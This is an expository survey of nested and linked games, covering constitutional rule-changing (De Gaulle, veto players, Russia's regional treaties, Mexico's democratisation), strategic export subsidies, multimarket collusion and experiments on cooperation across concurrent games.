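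LSE's *Politicisation and international negotiations* (2021) concludes that May's talks were no longer a two-level game but a nested one. It defines a two-level game as one that runs in sequence, with settled preferences at home. In a nested game, the two arenas operate at the same time, and preferences at home are unstable and respond to what happens abroad. This is a narrower use of the term than Tsebelis's, which covers both. The contrast also oversimplifies Putnam's theory. Putnam separates negotiation from ratification only for ease of explanation, and he describes how foreign pressure can "reverberate" at home, winning people over or provoking a backlash. He concludes that if the bargaining abroad changes what voters want, an analyst can't work out the domestic win-set first and then feed it into a model of the international talks.

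## Changing the rules as a move in a larger game

Theresa May had to get her deal through parliament under rules she could not change. Charles de Gaulle, as president of France in 1962, had more freedom to change the rules. Under the constitution of 1958, an electoral college of about 80,000 people, most of them local councillors, chose the president. De Gaulle wanted the voters to choose directly, but parliament was unlikely to agree, so he called a referendum on his own initiative, although Article 11 of the constitution required a recommendation from the government or a joint motion of both houses. As Tsebelis (2025) recounts in the introduction to *Changing the Rules*, most constitutional scholars called this unconstitutional. After the voters approved the change, the critics dropped their objections, arguing that the people's approval had erased any irregularity.

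De Gaulle's move was an example of institutional design, Tsebelis's second kind of nested game. The players were competing both for the presidency and over the rules of that contest. Choosing rules means choosing among games with different likely results.

A player who wants new rules has to compare what each set of rules would bring over the years it is likely to last. The Labour activists faced a similar calculation, with a loss now and continuing gains later. Alexopoulos (2005), in a review of the Greek edition of *Nested Games*, adds that a game over rules often takes longer to produce gains than the game an observer is watching.

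### Who gains from a new rule

Tsebelis sorts institutions by who benefits. *Efficient* institutions serve all or nearly all the players, such as Belgium's power-sharing rules, which spare both language communities a breakdown that neither wants. *Redistributive* institutions serve one coalition at the expense of another, and they come in two forms. Winners use *consolidating* institutions to make their own position safer, while losers use *new deal* institutions to split the winning coalition and join part of it to become winners.

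France is the book's example of consolidation, because each winning coalition adopted rules that suited it. In 1985 the governing Socialists, who expected heavy losses under the two-round system, replaced it with proportional representation. The Right still narrowly won the 1986 election and brought the two-round system back within months. The new deal example is the Labour Party, which in 1981 gave activists and trade unions a share in choosing the leader, previously chosen by MPs alone. Tsebelis argues that the unions' move to the left in the 1970s mattered more than the new rules, which only reflected it.

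Some institutions are hard to classify as either efficient or redistributive. Belgium's equal split of cabinet posts may prevent breakdowns, but it also shifts power from the Dutch-speaking majority to the French-speaking minority. Whether it counts as efficient depends on whether one compares it with deadlock or with majority rule.

Tsebelis complains that most theorists see only one type of institution. Marxists tend to treat all institutions as redistributive, and economists tend to treat them all as efficient. In *Power and Political Institutions*, the political scientist Terry Moe makes a similar complaint about Tsebelis's own school, rational choice. He says its theory of institutions is fundamentally a theory of cooperation that treats power as peripheral.

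Which type of rule players choose depends on what they know. As Alexopoulos explains the argument, players who know what results a rule will produce are in effect voting on those results when they vote on the rule. Tsebelis expects such players to choose redistributive rules, and whoever can put together a large enough coalition to win. Other scholars had expected them to choose rules that benefit everybody, since such rules meet less resistance.

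In a hypothetical example, three groups vote on a new rule, and two votes are enough to adopt it.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Efficient rule | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Redistributive rule | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |

If the groups know which column is theirs, A and B vote for the redistributive rule, even though it produces less in total. If none of them knows, each expects 3.33 on average from the redistributive rule, so all three vote for the efficient one. With partial knowledge, a group prefers the redistributive rule if it is more than 80% sure of getting 5, and the rule passes if two groups are that confident.

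A and B's position isn't secure, however. C can propose a rule worth 6 to B, 4 to itself and nothing to A, and B will accept. A can then offer C an even split of 5 each, and the bidding can go on forever, because under majority voting some other division always beats the current one. A rule's payoffs are therefore not enough to predict how long it will last. Groups that expect to take turns losing might settle for the efficient rule after all.

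Riker called the art of finding such moves *heresthetics*. Tsebelis offers no full theory of institutional design, mainly because this art is unpredictable. Even an analyst who thought of a new rule before the politicians did would have to know what they expect from it, and their expectations depend on events they cannot clearly foresee.

### Which rules can be changed

In his later work, Tsebelis addresses the more manageable question of how far players can change what already exists. His answer, developed in the article *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and the book *Veto Players* (2002), centers on the *veto player*, an actor whose agreement is necessary for a change. A president, a second chamber or a coalition partner can all be veto players. As Zucchini summarizes the result, policy changes little when there are many veto players with widely different views.

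The same reasoning applies to constitutions, except that the veto players are different and usually more numerous. The *core* of a constitution is the set of provisions that nobody can amend, given the amendment rules and what the actors want. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, the second chapter of the 2025 book, illustrates this with seven legislators at positions 1 to 7 on a line. If an amendment needs five votes, nobody can move a provision at 3, because legislators 3 to 7 oppose any move to the left and legislators 1 to 3 oppose any move to the right. The core then runs from 3 to 5, or from 2 to 6 if an amendment needs six votes.

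Suppose opinion then swings sharply to the right, and the seven now stand at 1, 2, 3.5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. (The swing is Tsebelis's example, and the exact positions are an illustration.)

| Votes needed | Core before the swing | Core after the swing | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 only | 6 only | a provision at 4 can move to 6 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 to 5 | 3.5 to 8 | only provisions between 3 and 3.5 |
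| 6 of 7 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 9 | nothing |

Five of the seven legislators have changed their minds, three of them drastically, but under the strictest rule the constitution does not change because legislator 2 has not changed position. Most constitutional disputes involve more than one dimension, and then the core under simple majority is usually empty: every provision would lose to some rival proposal, as in the contest between A, B and C. Requiring a larger majority, or the consent of another body, is a way to stop the succession of rival proposals.

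Scholars disagree about whether amendment rules affect how often constitutions are amended. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that the formal rules had no significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. They proposed that each country has its own amendment culture. Tsebelis covers just over 100 democracies, where governments generally obey the constitution, and separates important amendments from trivial ones. He finds that countries with strict rules amend rarely, while countries with lenient rules vary a great deal, since an easy procedure does not give anyone a reason to use it. The pattern is clearer for important amendments than for all amendments together, though the ratings of importance come from country experts, sometimes from only one.

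Some countries amend their constitutions much more than their rules would predict. Tsebelis attributes this to length, because a long constitution covers many matters that later generations want to change. The causation could also run the other way, since amendments tend to add text. Preferences also matter as much as procedures. In Mexico, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and approval by a majority of the states, but politicians amend the constitution frequently because they have often had coalitions large enough to meet these requirements.

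### A special deal for one region

Counting veto players shows whether a new rule can pass, but a rule that passes may turn people who had been content into opponents. *Understanding the Multinational Game* (Zuber 2011) models one such case, in which a federal state gives one region more autonomy than the others. Quebec, Catalonia and Tatarstan have sought or had this status.

In this game, a national minority dominates one region and threatens to secede. The central government, which represents the majority, can agree to new terms or refuse, and the minority can stay or leave. In each cell, the central government's payoff comes first.

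| Confrontation game | Minority stays | Minority leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Centre agrees to new terms** | new terms: 3, 3 | secession: 1, 4 |
| **Centre refuses** | status quo: 4, 1 | war: 2, 2 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so war is the only equilibrium, although both sides would prefer new terms. Zuber argues that even the weaker side would fight because guerrilla methods can make up for a large difference in military strength, so both sides may think they could win.

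Zuber then asks what could make the minority stay. Let R be the revenue from the region's oil (not the reward R of the two-by-two games), F the share that goes to the federal government, and C the cost of seceding. Staying gives the minority R − F and seceding gives it R − C, so it does better by staying when

R − F > R − C,

which means that F must be smaller than C. The centre can bring this about by lowering F for that region alone.

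Suppose a federation has ten regions, each with a revenue of 100, and its central government needs 350. If all the regions contribute equally, each pays 35. The minority region could secede at a cost of 30, which would leave it with 70, compared with 65 inside the federation. If the centre cuts the region's payment to 20, the region keeps 80 and has no reason to leave.

The lower share does not prevent war by itself. The minority now likes the new terms best, but the centre still does better by refusing them, whatever the minority does. The minority expects a refusal and prefers war to the old status quo, so the equilibrium is still war. To avoid war, the centre has to bind itself to the new terms, and Zuber argues that it can do so by writing the region's special status into constitutional law. The minority can then rely on the promise, and both sides get a payoff of 3 or better.

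The new rule creates a problem in another arena because the other regions, which used to be equal to the minority region, now rank below it. Zuber calls what follows the upgrade game. An ordinary region can accept the federal rules or take extra powers without permission, and the centre can offer it an upgrade or refuse. The numbers in brackets are alternative payoffs that apply when the centre would rather make a deal than defend the unequal status quo, and offers enough to make the region want one too.

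| Upgrade game | Region accepts the rules | Region takes powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Centre offers an upgrade** | upgrade deal: 3, 3 (4, 4) | weak centre: 2, 4 (2, 3) |
| **Centre refuses** | unequal status quo: 4, 2 (3, 2) | failed federation: 1, 1 (1, 1) |

With the first set of payoffs, the game is chicken, and whoever moves first wins. A strong region that looks ready to act can therefore push the centre into a deal. With the payoffs in brackets, the game has one equilibrium, not the three Zuber counts, because each side does better by cooperating whatever the other does. The correction helps her argument, since it makes an upgrade deal more certain.

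The centre therefore has a good strategy in each game, but the two strategies conflict. Peace with the minority depends on its special status, and each upgrade makes that status less special. This differs from Tsebelis's own cases, where a bad move in one arena is the best move overall, because in Zuber's cases good moves in two arenas undermine each other.

The ten-region illustration gives this a price. The centre still needs 350, and every region on special terms pays 20.

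| Regions on special terms | Payment from each ordinary region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 38.8 |
| 5 | 50 |

The first deal costs the other regions very little, so their early complaints are probably about rank. Spanish politicians call the demand for equal treatment *café para todos*, or coffee for everybody. Each later deal costs the remaining regions more, so they have a better reason to ask for their own. If the centre gives up and returns to equal payments, every region pays 35 and the minority region again does better by leaving.

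Under Zuber's condition, the minority stays as long as F is below C, whatever other regions pay. Upgrades elsewhere therefore bring back the threat of secession only if they force the centre to raise F again or if the minority cares about its rank as well as its revenue. Zuber assumes the minority cares about rank, but the condition does not include this.

### Russia in the 1990s

Russia went through both games within a few years. In 1990 and 1991 the leaders of 25 of its territories for national minorities declared sovereignty. The Federation Treaty of March 1992 gave the republics, the highest-ranking of these territories, the title of states and recognised their peoples as owners of the land and natural resources. Most of the republics signed, but Tatarstan and Chechnya, which had gone furthest towards independence, refused.

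In 1993 a constitutional assembly met to write permanent rules, and it divided along the lines the model predicts. The republics wanted a union of sovereign nations, and the ethnically Russian regions wanted all units to be equal. Both sides needed President Boris Yeltsin, who used the division to increase his own powers. After the assembly failed to agree, Yeltsin dissolved parliament and put his own draft to a plebiscite. It was approved by 58.4% of voters, although a majority in the republics voted against it. Article 5 of the constitution declares all units equal but lets only republics have their own constitutions.

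Yeltsin's government then made separate treaties with individual regions. Tatarstan signed first, in February 1994, on terms close to shared sovereignty. In 1996 it kept 84.7% of the taxes raised on its territory, against 56.8% for the average region. Sverdlovsk, a rich industrial region in the Urals, had already declared itself a republic in 1993, and its governor, Eduard Rossel, demanded the same economic rights as the republics. Sverdlovsk got its own treaty in January 1996, six months before Yeltsin stood for re-election. Other regions complained and then received treaties too, bringing the total to 46 by June 1998. From 1997 the government tried to make the treaties more uniform, a change that Tatarstan and two other republics had opposed in advance.

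The centre never offered Chechnya a comparable deal, and Russian troops invaded in December 1994. This contrast with Tatarstan is the best evidence for the first half of the model, but it compares only two regions, which differed in many ways. Zuber calls the Russian case a plausibility probe and admits that nobody can know whether an early offer would have prevented the war. The timing of the Sverdlovsk treaty also suggests a simpler motive for some of the deals, that Yeltsin needed governors to deliver votes.

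Later events show how much depended on whether the centre could bind itself. Vladimir Putin's government let Tatarstan's treaty expire in 2017, and Tatarstan did not try to leave. In Zuber's terms, two wars in Chechnya had raised C so much that the minority would accept a much higher F.

### Elections in which the rules are at stake

Andreas Schedler's article *The Nested Game of Democratization by Elections* (2002) is about authoritarian regimes that hold multiparty elections and manipulate them. In these regimes, parties compete for votes in one game and struggle over electoral reform in another at the same time, and success in either game can help in the other. In established democracies, parties mostly compete for votes and leave the basic rules alone.

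For example, suppose manipulation moves 8 points of the vote from the opposition to the ruling party. The opposition then needs more than 58% support to win. With 54% it loses, but it would win if a reform cut the manipulation to 3 points. It may therefore do better to boycott an election and give up seats, if the boycott embarrasses the regime into reform. An observer who counted only the seats in that election would think the boycott was a mistake.

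Mexico shows how the two games can influence each other. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed since 1929. After the 1988 election, which many Mexicans believed it had stolen, it held only about half the seats in the lower house and could no longer amend the constitution alone. The party needed votes from the conservative opposition, which wanted electoral reform in return. Mexico created an electoral institute in 1990 and made it independent of the government in 1996. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

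The cycle can also reverse, because a ruling party that wins by a large margin can write worse rules. Mexico's rulers made each concession while they still expected to win. The model of a nested contest explains why they might miscalculate gradually, but it doesn't predict which regimes will lose power through their own reforms and which will stop reforming in time.

### Rules about rules

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources, described a similar structure outside party politics. McGinnis counts her attention to nested levels of analysis as part of her legacy. Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. *Operational* rules govern daily conduct, such as a rota that assigns each fishing boat a spot for the day. *Collective-choice* rules determine who may draw up or change the rota, and how. *Constitutional* rules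 determine who may make the collective-choice rules, as when national law gives fishing cooperatives the right to run their own affairs. Players at one level treat the rules of the level above as fixed, and those rules are usually slower and harder to change.

Tsebelis also describes three levels, but they start higher up, with ordinary laws and court rulings at the bottom, constitutional amendments in the middle, and the replacement of a whole constitution at the top. People who lose at one level can try another. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed American women equal rights, passed Congress in the early 1970s but never got the approval it needed from three quarters of the states. Decades later Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at the tyre company Goodyear, sued over unequal pay and lost in the Supreme Court because she had complained too late. Congress then changed the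 deadline by ordinary law.

If every rule depends on a higher rule that players can also change, an analysis has no obvious place to stop. Riker raised the problem in 1980. If majorities can't settle on a policy because another policy always beats it, they should have the same trouble settling on rules, since people choose rules for the policies they produce. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, ask whether changeable rules are "too wobbly a foundation for the study of institutions".

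In practice the higher rules are often harder to change. McElwain, who studied 19 democracies since the Second World War, found that parties were less likely to change an electoral system when the constitution specified it in detail. In the United States Senate, as Shepsle (2016) explains, ending debate takes three fifths of the senators, but two thirds of those voting on a proposal to change the Senate's own rules. A simple majority can still get around this protection. In 2013 a majority voted to reinterpret the three-fifths rule so that it no longer covered most nominations, and the Senate kept the new interpretation.

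Rules may also last because of their links to other games. In *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, Busch and Muthoo explain why players keep rules that are bad for the group as a whole. A player will block a rule change on one issue if it would weaken their bargaining position on other issues and the other players can't compensate them.

An analyst can also choose a stopping point to suit the question. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, treat some features of a situation as fixed when asking whether an institution will hold, and as variable when asking how it develops over the long run. This works well if those features change slowly, but it would work badly for Russia in the 1990s, where the treaties changed the players' positions every few months.

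The highest rule has no further rule to protect it, so its authority must come from something else. Tsebelis argues in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022) that a constitution is a self-enforcing contract. People follow it because they expect others to follow it, and someone who breaks it alone will face resistance from the rest. This is an equilibrium like that of the stag hunt, and the chain of rules protecting other rules ends with what people expect of each other. The French constitution did not authorise De Gaulle's referendum, but once voters had approved the change and its critics had given way, nobody could gain by treating it as void.

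Expectations are harder to read than legal texts, and the people who interpret the texts are also players in the game. When President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia wanted a third term, the constitutional court blocked the referendum that would have allowed it. In Bolivia, voters refused in 2016 to lift the limit on presidential terms, but a year later the constitutional court ruled the limit unconstitutional. An analyst could not have predicted both rulings from the two constitutions alone.

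Tsebelis accepts that the analysis fails when somebody replaces the whole constitution, because the payoffs are unknown until long afterwards. The officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 ruled for seven years, and their leaders then went to prison for life. Whether the coup was a good choice for them depends on how they valued seven years of power against a life sentence, and in 1967 they could not have known that this would be the outcome.

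## Linked games in economics

De Gaulle changed the rules of a contest he was playing in. Governments also intervene in contests between other players, and the standard example in economics is a subsidy for a national firm that competes abroad. In textbook models with many small competitors, such a subsidy only lets foreigners buy the country's goods more cheaply. In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1985, Brander and Spencer (1984) explain why a government might still want to pay it.

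### Governments above firms

Their explanation depends on there being very few firms. Suppose one firm in each of two countries makes the same product and ships all of it to a third country. The margin on each unit, which is the price minus the cost of making it, is 12 minus the total shipped. A firm that ships x while its rival ships y earns x(12 − x − y), which is highest when x is half of 12 − y. When each firm ships 4, neither can earn more by changing only its own shipment. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

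Now the home government announces, before the firms decide, that it will pay its firm 3 for each unit it ships. The home firm's best choice becomes half of 15 − y, and in the new equilibrium it ships 6 while the rival ships 3. The margin drops to 3. The home firm collects 36, of which 18 is taxpayers' money, so the country earns 18 instead of 16. The rival's profit falls from 16 to 9.

The payment only moves money from taxpayers to the firm. The country gains because the rival ships less, which the firm couldn't have brought about alone. If the firm promised to ship 6, and the rival believed this and cut back to 3, the firm would do better by shipping 4.5, so the rival has no reason to believe the promise. With the subsidy, 6 is the firm's best choice. Brander and Spencer prove that the best subsidy leads the firm to the output it would choose if it could commit to one before its rival. They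 assume that firms believe the government's announcement, perhaps because the government has a reputation to protect.

The other government can make the same calculation. If the rival country pays a subsidy of s, the home country's best subsidy is 3 − s/4. The two subsidies are best replies to each other when both governments pay 2.4. Each firm then ships 4.8, the margin is 2.4, and each country earns 11.52. The table gives each country's profit net of the subsidy, with the home country first.

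| | Rival pays nothing | Rival pays 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Home pays nothing** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Home pays 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma between the governments, and each of its four cells corresponds to the equilibrium of a game between the firms. An observer who watched only one of these games would see either two companies shipping more than seemed profitable or two governments each paying for a policy that left its country poorer than if neither had paid.

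Because the governments meet repeatedly, they might agree to ban subsidies. A government that breaks the ban gets 18 once, then 11.52 in every later round if the other responds by subsidizing permanently. Keeping the ban earns 16 a round, which is worthwhile when the discount factor is about 0.31 or more, so by this measure the ban should be easy to keep. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) outlawed export subsidies except on certain primary products, and according to Spencer's *Capital subsidies* (1988), governments therefore rarely used them for manufactured goods. Brander and Spencer expected such rules to need regular reinforcement, since each country still has a reason to cheat.

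The two exporting countries could do even better by taxing exports. If each set a tax of 3, each firm would export 3 and each country would earn 18, the most they can earn with equal shares. This agreement is a cartel run by governments, and it is harder to sustain. A country that broke it with its best reply, a subsidy of 3.75, would earn about 28 in that round, so the necessary discount factor rises to 0.61.

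The dilemma hurts the two exporting countries, which together lose about 9, but the subsidies raise total shipments from 8 to 9.6 and lower the price, so buyers gain about 14. The importing country can also gain by charging a tariff. In the illustration, its best tariff is 3 if nobody subsidises, and brings in 18. If all three governments choose their best replies, the subsidies fall to about 1.7, the tariff rises to about 3.4, and tariff revenue goes up by 30%. Brander and Spencer derive the same percentage increase for any case with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs. Each exporting country is left with less than 6. An importer may also use a *countervailing duty*, a tariff meant to cancel a subsidy. Spencer notes that a duty of one dollar a unit exactly offsets an export subsidy of one dollar a unit. She therefore examines subsidies to capital, where the offset is less simple.

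The case for a subsidy can fail even if no other government reacts. Brander and Spencer warn that a unit of public money may cost the economy more than one unit, because taxes discourage useful activity. In the illustration, a subsidy of 3 costs the government 18 and leaves the country with a gain of 2, so it stops being worthwhile once the extra cost of each unit of public money passes 11%. If the extra cost is above a third, no subsidy is worthwhile.

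The best policy also depends on how the firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed that it can be an export tax if firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose the two products differ slightly, cost nothing to make, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus the rival's price. Without intervention, both firms charge 4 and earn 32. If the home country taxes exports at about 0.54 a unit, its firm raises its price to 4.29 and the rival responds by raising its own to 4.07. The home country's income, including tax revenue, rises to 32.14, while the rival gains more, earning 33.15. A government therefore has to know which game the firms are playing before it can decide whether to subsidize or tax their exports.

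### The same rivals in several markets

Firms can also link their own games. Two airlines that compete on one route usually compete on others, and two cement companies may compete in a dozen regions. Economists call this *multimarket contact* and have long suspected that it softens competition, because a firm that cuts its price in one market risks retaliation in the others. Cooperation in this setting means keeping prices high at customers' expense, often without any explicit agreement.

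Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when contact across several markets helps firms collude. Their argument starts from the standard condition for cooperation under permanent punishment, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The following payoffs for two markets are illustrative.

| | T | R | P | S | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
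| Game B | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3/5 |

Cooperation is harder to sustain in game B because the temptation to defect is larger. If the firms agree that a defection in either market ends cooperation in both, a firm that defects in one may as well defect in both. It then earns 4 + 6 once and 1 + 1 in every later round, compared with 3 + 3 in every round for cooperating. The threshold discount factor for cooperation becomes (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 1/2.

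At a discount factor of 0.55, the future loss from a breakdown is worth about 2.44 in each market. This exceeds the temptation of 1 in game A by 1.44 but falls short of the temptation of 3 in game B by 0.56. Linking the games uses the surplus from A to cover the gap in B, without making either firm more patient or changing either market.

This also explains why linking two identical games adds nothing. Two copies of game B double both the temptation (12 − 6) and the later loss per round (6 − 2), so the threshold is still 3/5 and there is no spare threat to move. The same is true if one market is ten times the size of the other, since every payoff in it grows in proportion. Linking can help only if the markets differ in how tempting defection is compared with the punishment.

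Linking can also destroy cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.40, firms that treat the markets separately can cooperate in A. If they link the markets, each firm expects to gain 4 by defecting in both and to lose only 2.67 later, so cooperation fails in A as well.

| Discount factor | Markets kept separate | A breach in one ends both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | no cooperation | no cooperation |
| 0.40 | A only | no cooperation |
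| 0.55 | A only | both |
| 0.70 | both | both |

Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, point out that a casual reader of the literature could miss the case in which contact across markets hurts firms. In theory, firms can avoid this harm by keeping the markets separate, as long as they recognize when contact would hurt them.

Linking markets is even riskier when firms can't observe each other perfectly. Suppose that in any round there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in one market and a 1% chance in the other. If an alarm permanently ends cooperation only in the market where it occurs, cooperation in the second market lasts 100 rounds on average. If an alarm in either market ends cooperation in both, it lasts about 17. Charles Thomas and Robert Willig called this contagion.

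The result about identical markets also has an exception, because it assumes that a firm values each extra unit of profit equally. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that managers' pay, taxes and imperfect financial markets tend to make extra profit worth less when a firm is already doing well. For example, suppose a firm plays two copies of game B and its objective is the square root of its total profit. It needs a discount factor of 0.55 to cooperate with two different rivals, but only 0.49 to cooperate with one rival that punishes in both markets. The gain from cheating in a second market is worth less to a firm that is already cheating in the first, and losing cooperation in both markets harms it more than twice as much as losing it in one.

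### Evidence from real markets

Airlines are well suited to studying linked games because the same carriers meet on hundreds of routes and their fares are public. William Evans and Ioannis Kessides reported in 1994 that American fares were higher on routes whose carriers also met on many others. In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (2014), Federico Ciliberto and Jonathan Williams estimated how far each pair of airlines took the other's profits into account when setting fares. Carriers with little contact did not cooperate at all, while carriers that met in many markets coordinated almost perfectly, and their prices were closer together and changed less often. More contact made a difference only where existing contact was low or moderate. We would expect this from pooled punishment, because once the threat is large enough to sustain full cooperation, increasing it has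 no further effect.

Montez and colleagues list similar findings for cement, mobile telephones, radio, hotels, hospitals and banking. All of these findings are hard to interpret because firms choose where to compete. Two airlines may both enter routes where fares are high for some other reason, or may prefer routes where they expect a rival to compete less aggressively. Either would produce the same correlation without any threat of retaliation. Early American mobile telephony avoids part of this problem. Parker and Roller explain in *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies* that the regulator licensed exactly two firms in each territory, so high profits could not attract a third.

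*Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) adds entry and exit to Bernheim and Whinston's model, which lets firms collude by staying out of each other's territories. These firms have no markets in common, so a study that measures contact by counting shared markets would record no contact between them, even though their collusion is the most complete kind.

### Linked games in the laboratory

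Experimenters can decide at random who meets whom, and several teams did this from the 1980s on. Some found that contact helped cooperation, one found no effect, and one found that it did harm. The theory requires players to have a known chance of meeting again, and only one of these experiments gave them that. It compared people playing one game with people playing two, so it could not separate the effect of contact from the effect of having more to think about.

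Laferrière, Montez and colleagues designed an experiment around the theory in *Multigame Contact* (2024), and their 2021 working paper reports it in detail. In Lausanne, 436 students played two prisoners' dilemmas in every round. In both games, each player earned 135 points for mutual cooperation, 60 for mutual defection and 45 for cooperating alone. Defecting alone earned 216 points in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one. Some students played both games with the same partner, and others played each game with a different partner. A match lasted at least three rounds and then continued with a fixed probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, which serves as the discount factor.

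With these payoffs, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.11 in the easy game, 0.52 in the hard game, and 0.38 when the two are linked. The interesting condition is therefore a discount factor of 0.5, at which students with one partner should be able to cooperate in both games and students with two partners only in the easy one.

Instead, average cooperation was statistically indistinguishable between the two groups in both games and at every continuation probability. But the link did affect how students responded to defection. At a continuation probability of 0.5, among students who had cooperated in both games and then met a defection in one, 25% of those with a single partner defected in both games in the next round, compared with 15% of those with two partners. Those with a single partner were also more likely to keep cooperating in both games (30% against 17%). Those with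 two partners usually responded by defecting in one game and cooperating in the other.

A second experiment, with 128 new students, made conditions more favorable to linking. The students played the hard game first and saw the result before they played the easy one. Someone who defected in the hard game could therefore be punished within the same round, which lowered the pooled threshold from 0.38 to 0.06. Cooperation was higher with one partner than with two in the hard game, but not in the easy game. The overall rates, 60% with one partner and 57% with two, were too close to tell apart. The table gives the share of outcomes in which both players cooperated, at a continuation probability of 0.5.

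| Both players cooperated in | One partner, games together | Two partners, games together | One partner, hard game first | Two partners, hard game first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| the hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| the easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

With one partner, pairs tended to either succeed or fail completely. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, so earnings were about the same. The theory describes what happens when the threat is never carried out. These students defected fairly often, out of greed, error or mistrust, and then lost cooperation in the easy game too, which they could have kept without linking. Montez and colleagues call it a conundrum that players did not stop linking when it went badly, since nothing prevented them from treating the games separately.

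In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, the same team (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2025) then paired a prisoners' dilemma with a stag hunt. Having the same partner in both games could reduce cooperation in the dilemma and coordination in the stag hunt, and it lowered earnings. This pairing seems ideal for linking because cooperation in a stag hunt needs no threat to sustain it. Players can therefore make that cooperation conditional on good behaviour in the dilemma. But many players punished defection only in the game where it occurred, which was too weak to deter it. Others occasionally punished across games, which disrupted both games but provided little deterrence.

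### Learning to link

Players may need more than an hour in a laboratory to learn. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, simulated a population of 50 players who meet in two games at once. In each game, a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other player 5 units in the first game or 3 in the second. A strategy sets the probability that a player cooperates after each way the other player could have acted in the last round. Occasionally a player copies someone who is doing better or tries a random strategy.

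| Cooperation rate | Games kept separate | Games linked |
|---|---|---|
| First game (benefit 5) | 74.1% | 87.2% |
| Second game (benefit 3) | 37.5% | 64.4% |

Linking the games helped most in the second, where cooperation was harder, and did not leave players worse off in the first. The successful strategies were versions of tit-for-tat based on play in both games. A player whose partner had not cooperated in one game became less likely to cooperate in either.

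Linking the games is an advantage because players can forgive more without inviting exploitation. When the games are separate, a strategy can sustain full cooperation only if the chance of forgiving a defection is at most 1 − c/b in each game, where b is the benefit and c the cost. This limit is 80% in the first game and 67% in the second. When the games are linked, the limit applies to the average chance of forgiveness across both games, weighted by their benefits. After a defection in the second game alone, that average may be as high as 87.5%. A player could therefore always forgive the defection in the second game and respond only in the first, by cooperating there 80% of the time.

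Linking games creates more ways to sustain cooperation, so learners who try strategies at random are more likely to come across one. This holds even for two identical games. Linking them doesn't enlarge the set of possible outcomes, as Bernheim and Whinston showed, but it can still make a good outcome easier to find. Once a population had settled on a cooperative strategy, the strategy held out against more than 18,000 randomly generated rivals on average, compared with about 1,000 when the games were separate. However, Donahue and colleagues found that linking slightly reduced cooperation when one of the games was a coordination game, in which cooperation is easy anyway.

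In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), two of whom had helped develop the model, tested its central prediction on 316 students in the UK. For at least 20 rounds, a student could give up 2 points in each game to give the partner 4 points in one and 3 in the other. Unlike the Lausanne team, they included a control group whose members played only one game.

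| Cooperation rate | One game only | Two games, same partner | Two games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner receives 4 | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Partner receives 3 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

Playing two games lowered cooperation by 16 to 18 points, whether students had the same partner in both or different partners, and three of the four differences from the control group are statistically significant. Students with the same partner linked their games. In the more valuable game, they cooperated about 90% of the time after the partner had cooperated in both games, and about 65% after the partner had cooperated only in the more valuable one. For students with different partners, the corresponding rates were 86% and 84%.

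The gap appeared in the first round, before anyone had a defection to punish, so retaliation cannot fully explain it. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may treat playing two games at once as a different kind of situation from playing one. Their simulations predicted more cooperation with a single partner, but the prediction could reverse when they gave the simulated players human limitations, such as adjusting behaviour in one game without considering its effect on the other, or carrying a habit from one game to another.

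Firms may be better than students at cooperating across linked games. They have staff who watch rivals' prices and far more money at stake, and the airlines in Ciliberto and Williams's data had dealt with each other for years. But evidence that the same players meet in several games and respond across them is not enough to show that the link increases cooperation. In the experiments, students in Lausanne and the UK did both and cooperated no more than anyone else.

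### Bargains between states

In international negotiations, *issue linkage* means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004) traces the idea to work by Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett in 1979 and James Sebenius in 1983. Henk Folmer, Pierre von Mouche and Shannon Ragland brought it into environmental economics in 1993 under the name *interconnected games*, proposing it as an alternative to paying countries to cooperate. Their sequel, *Interconnected games and international environmental problems, II* (1995), models countries that exchange trade concessions for help with pollution.

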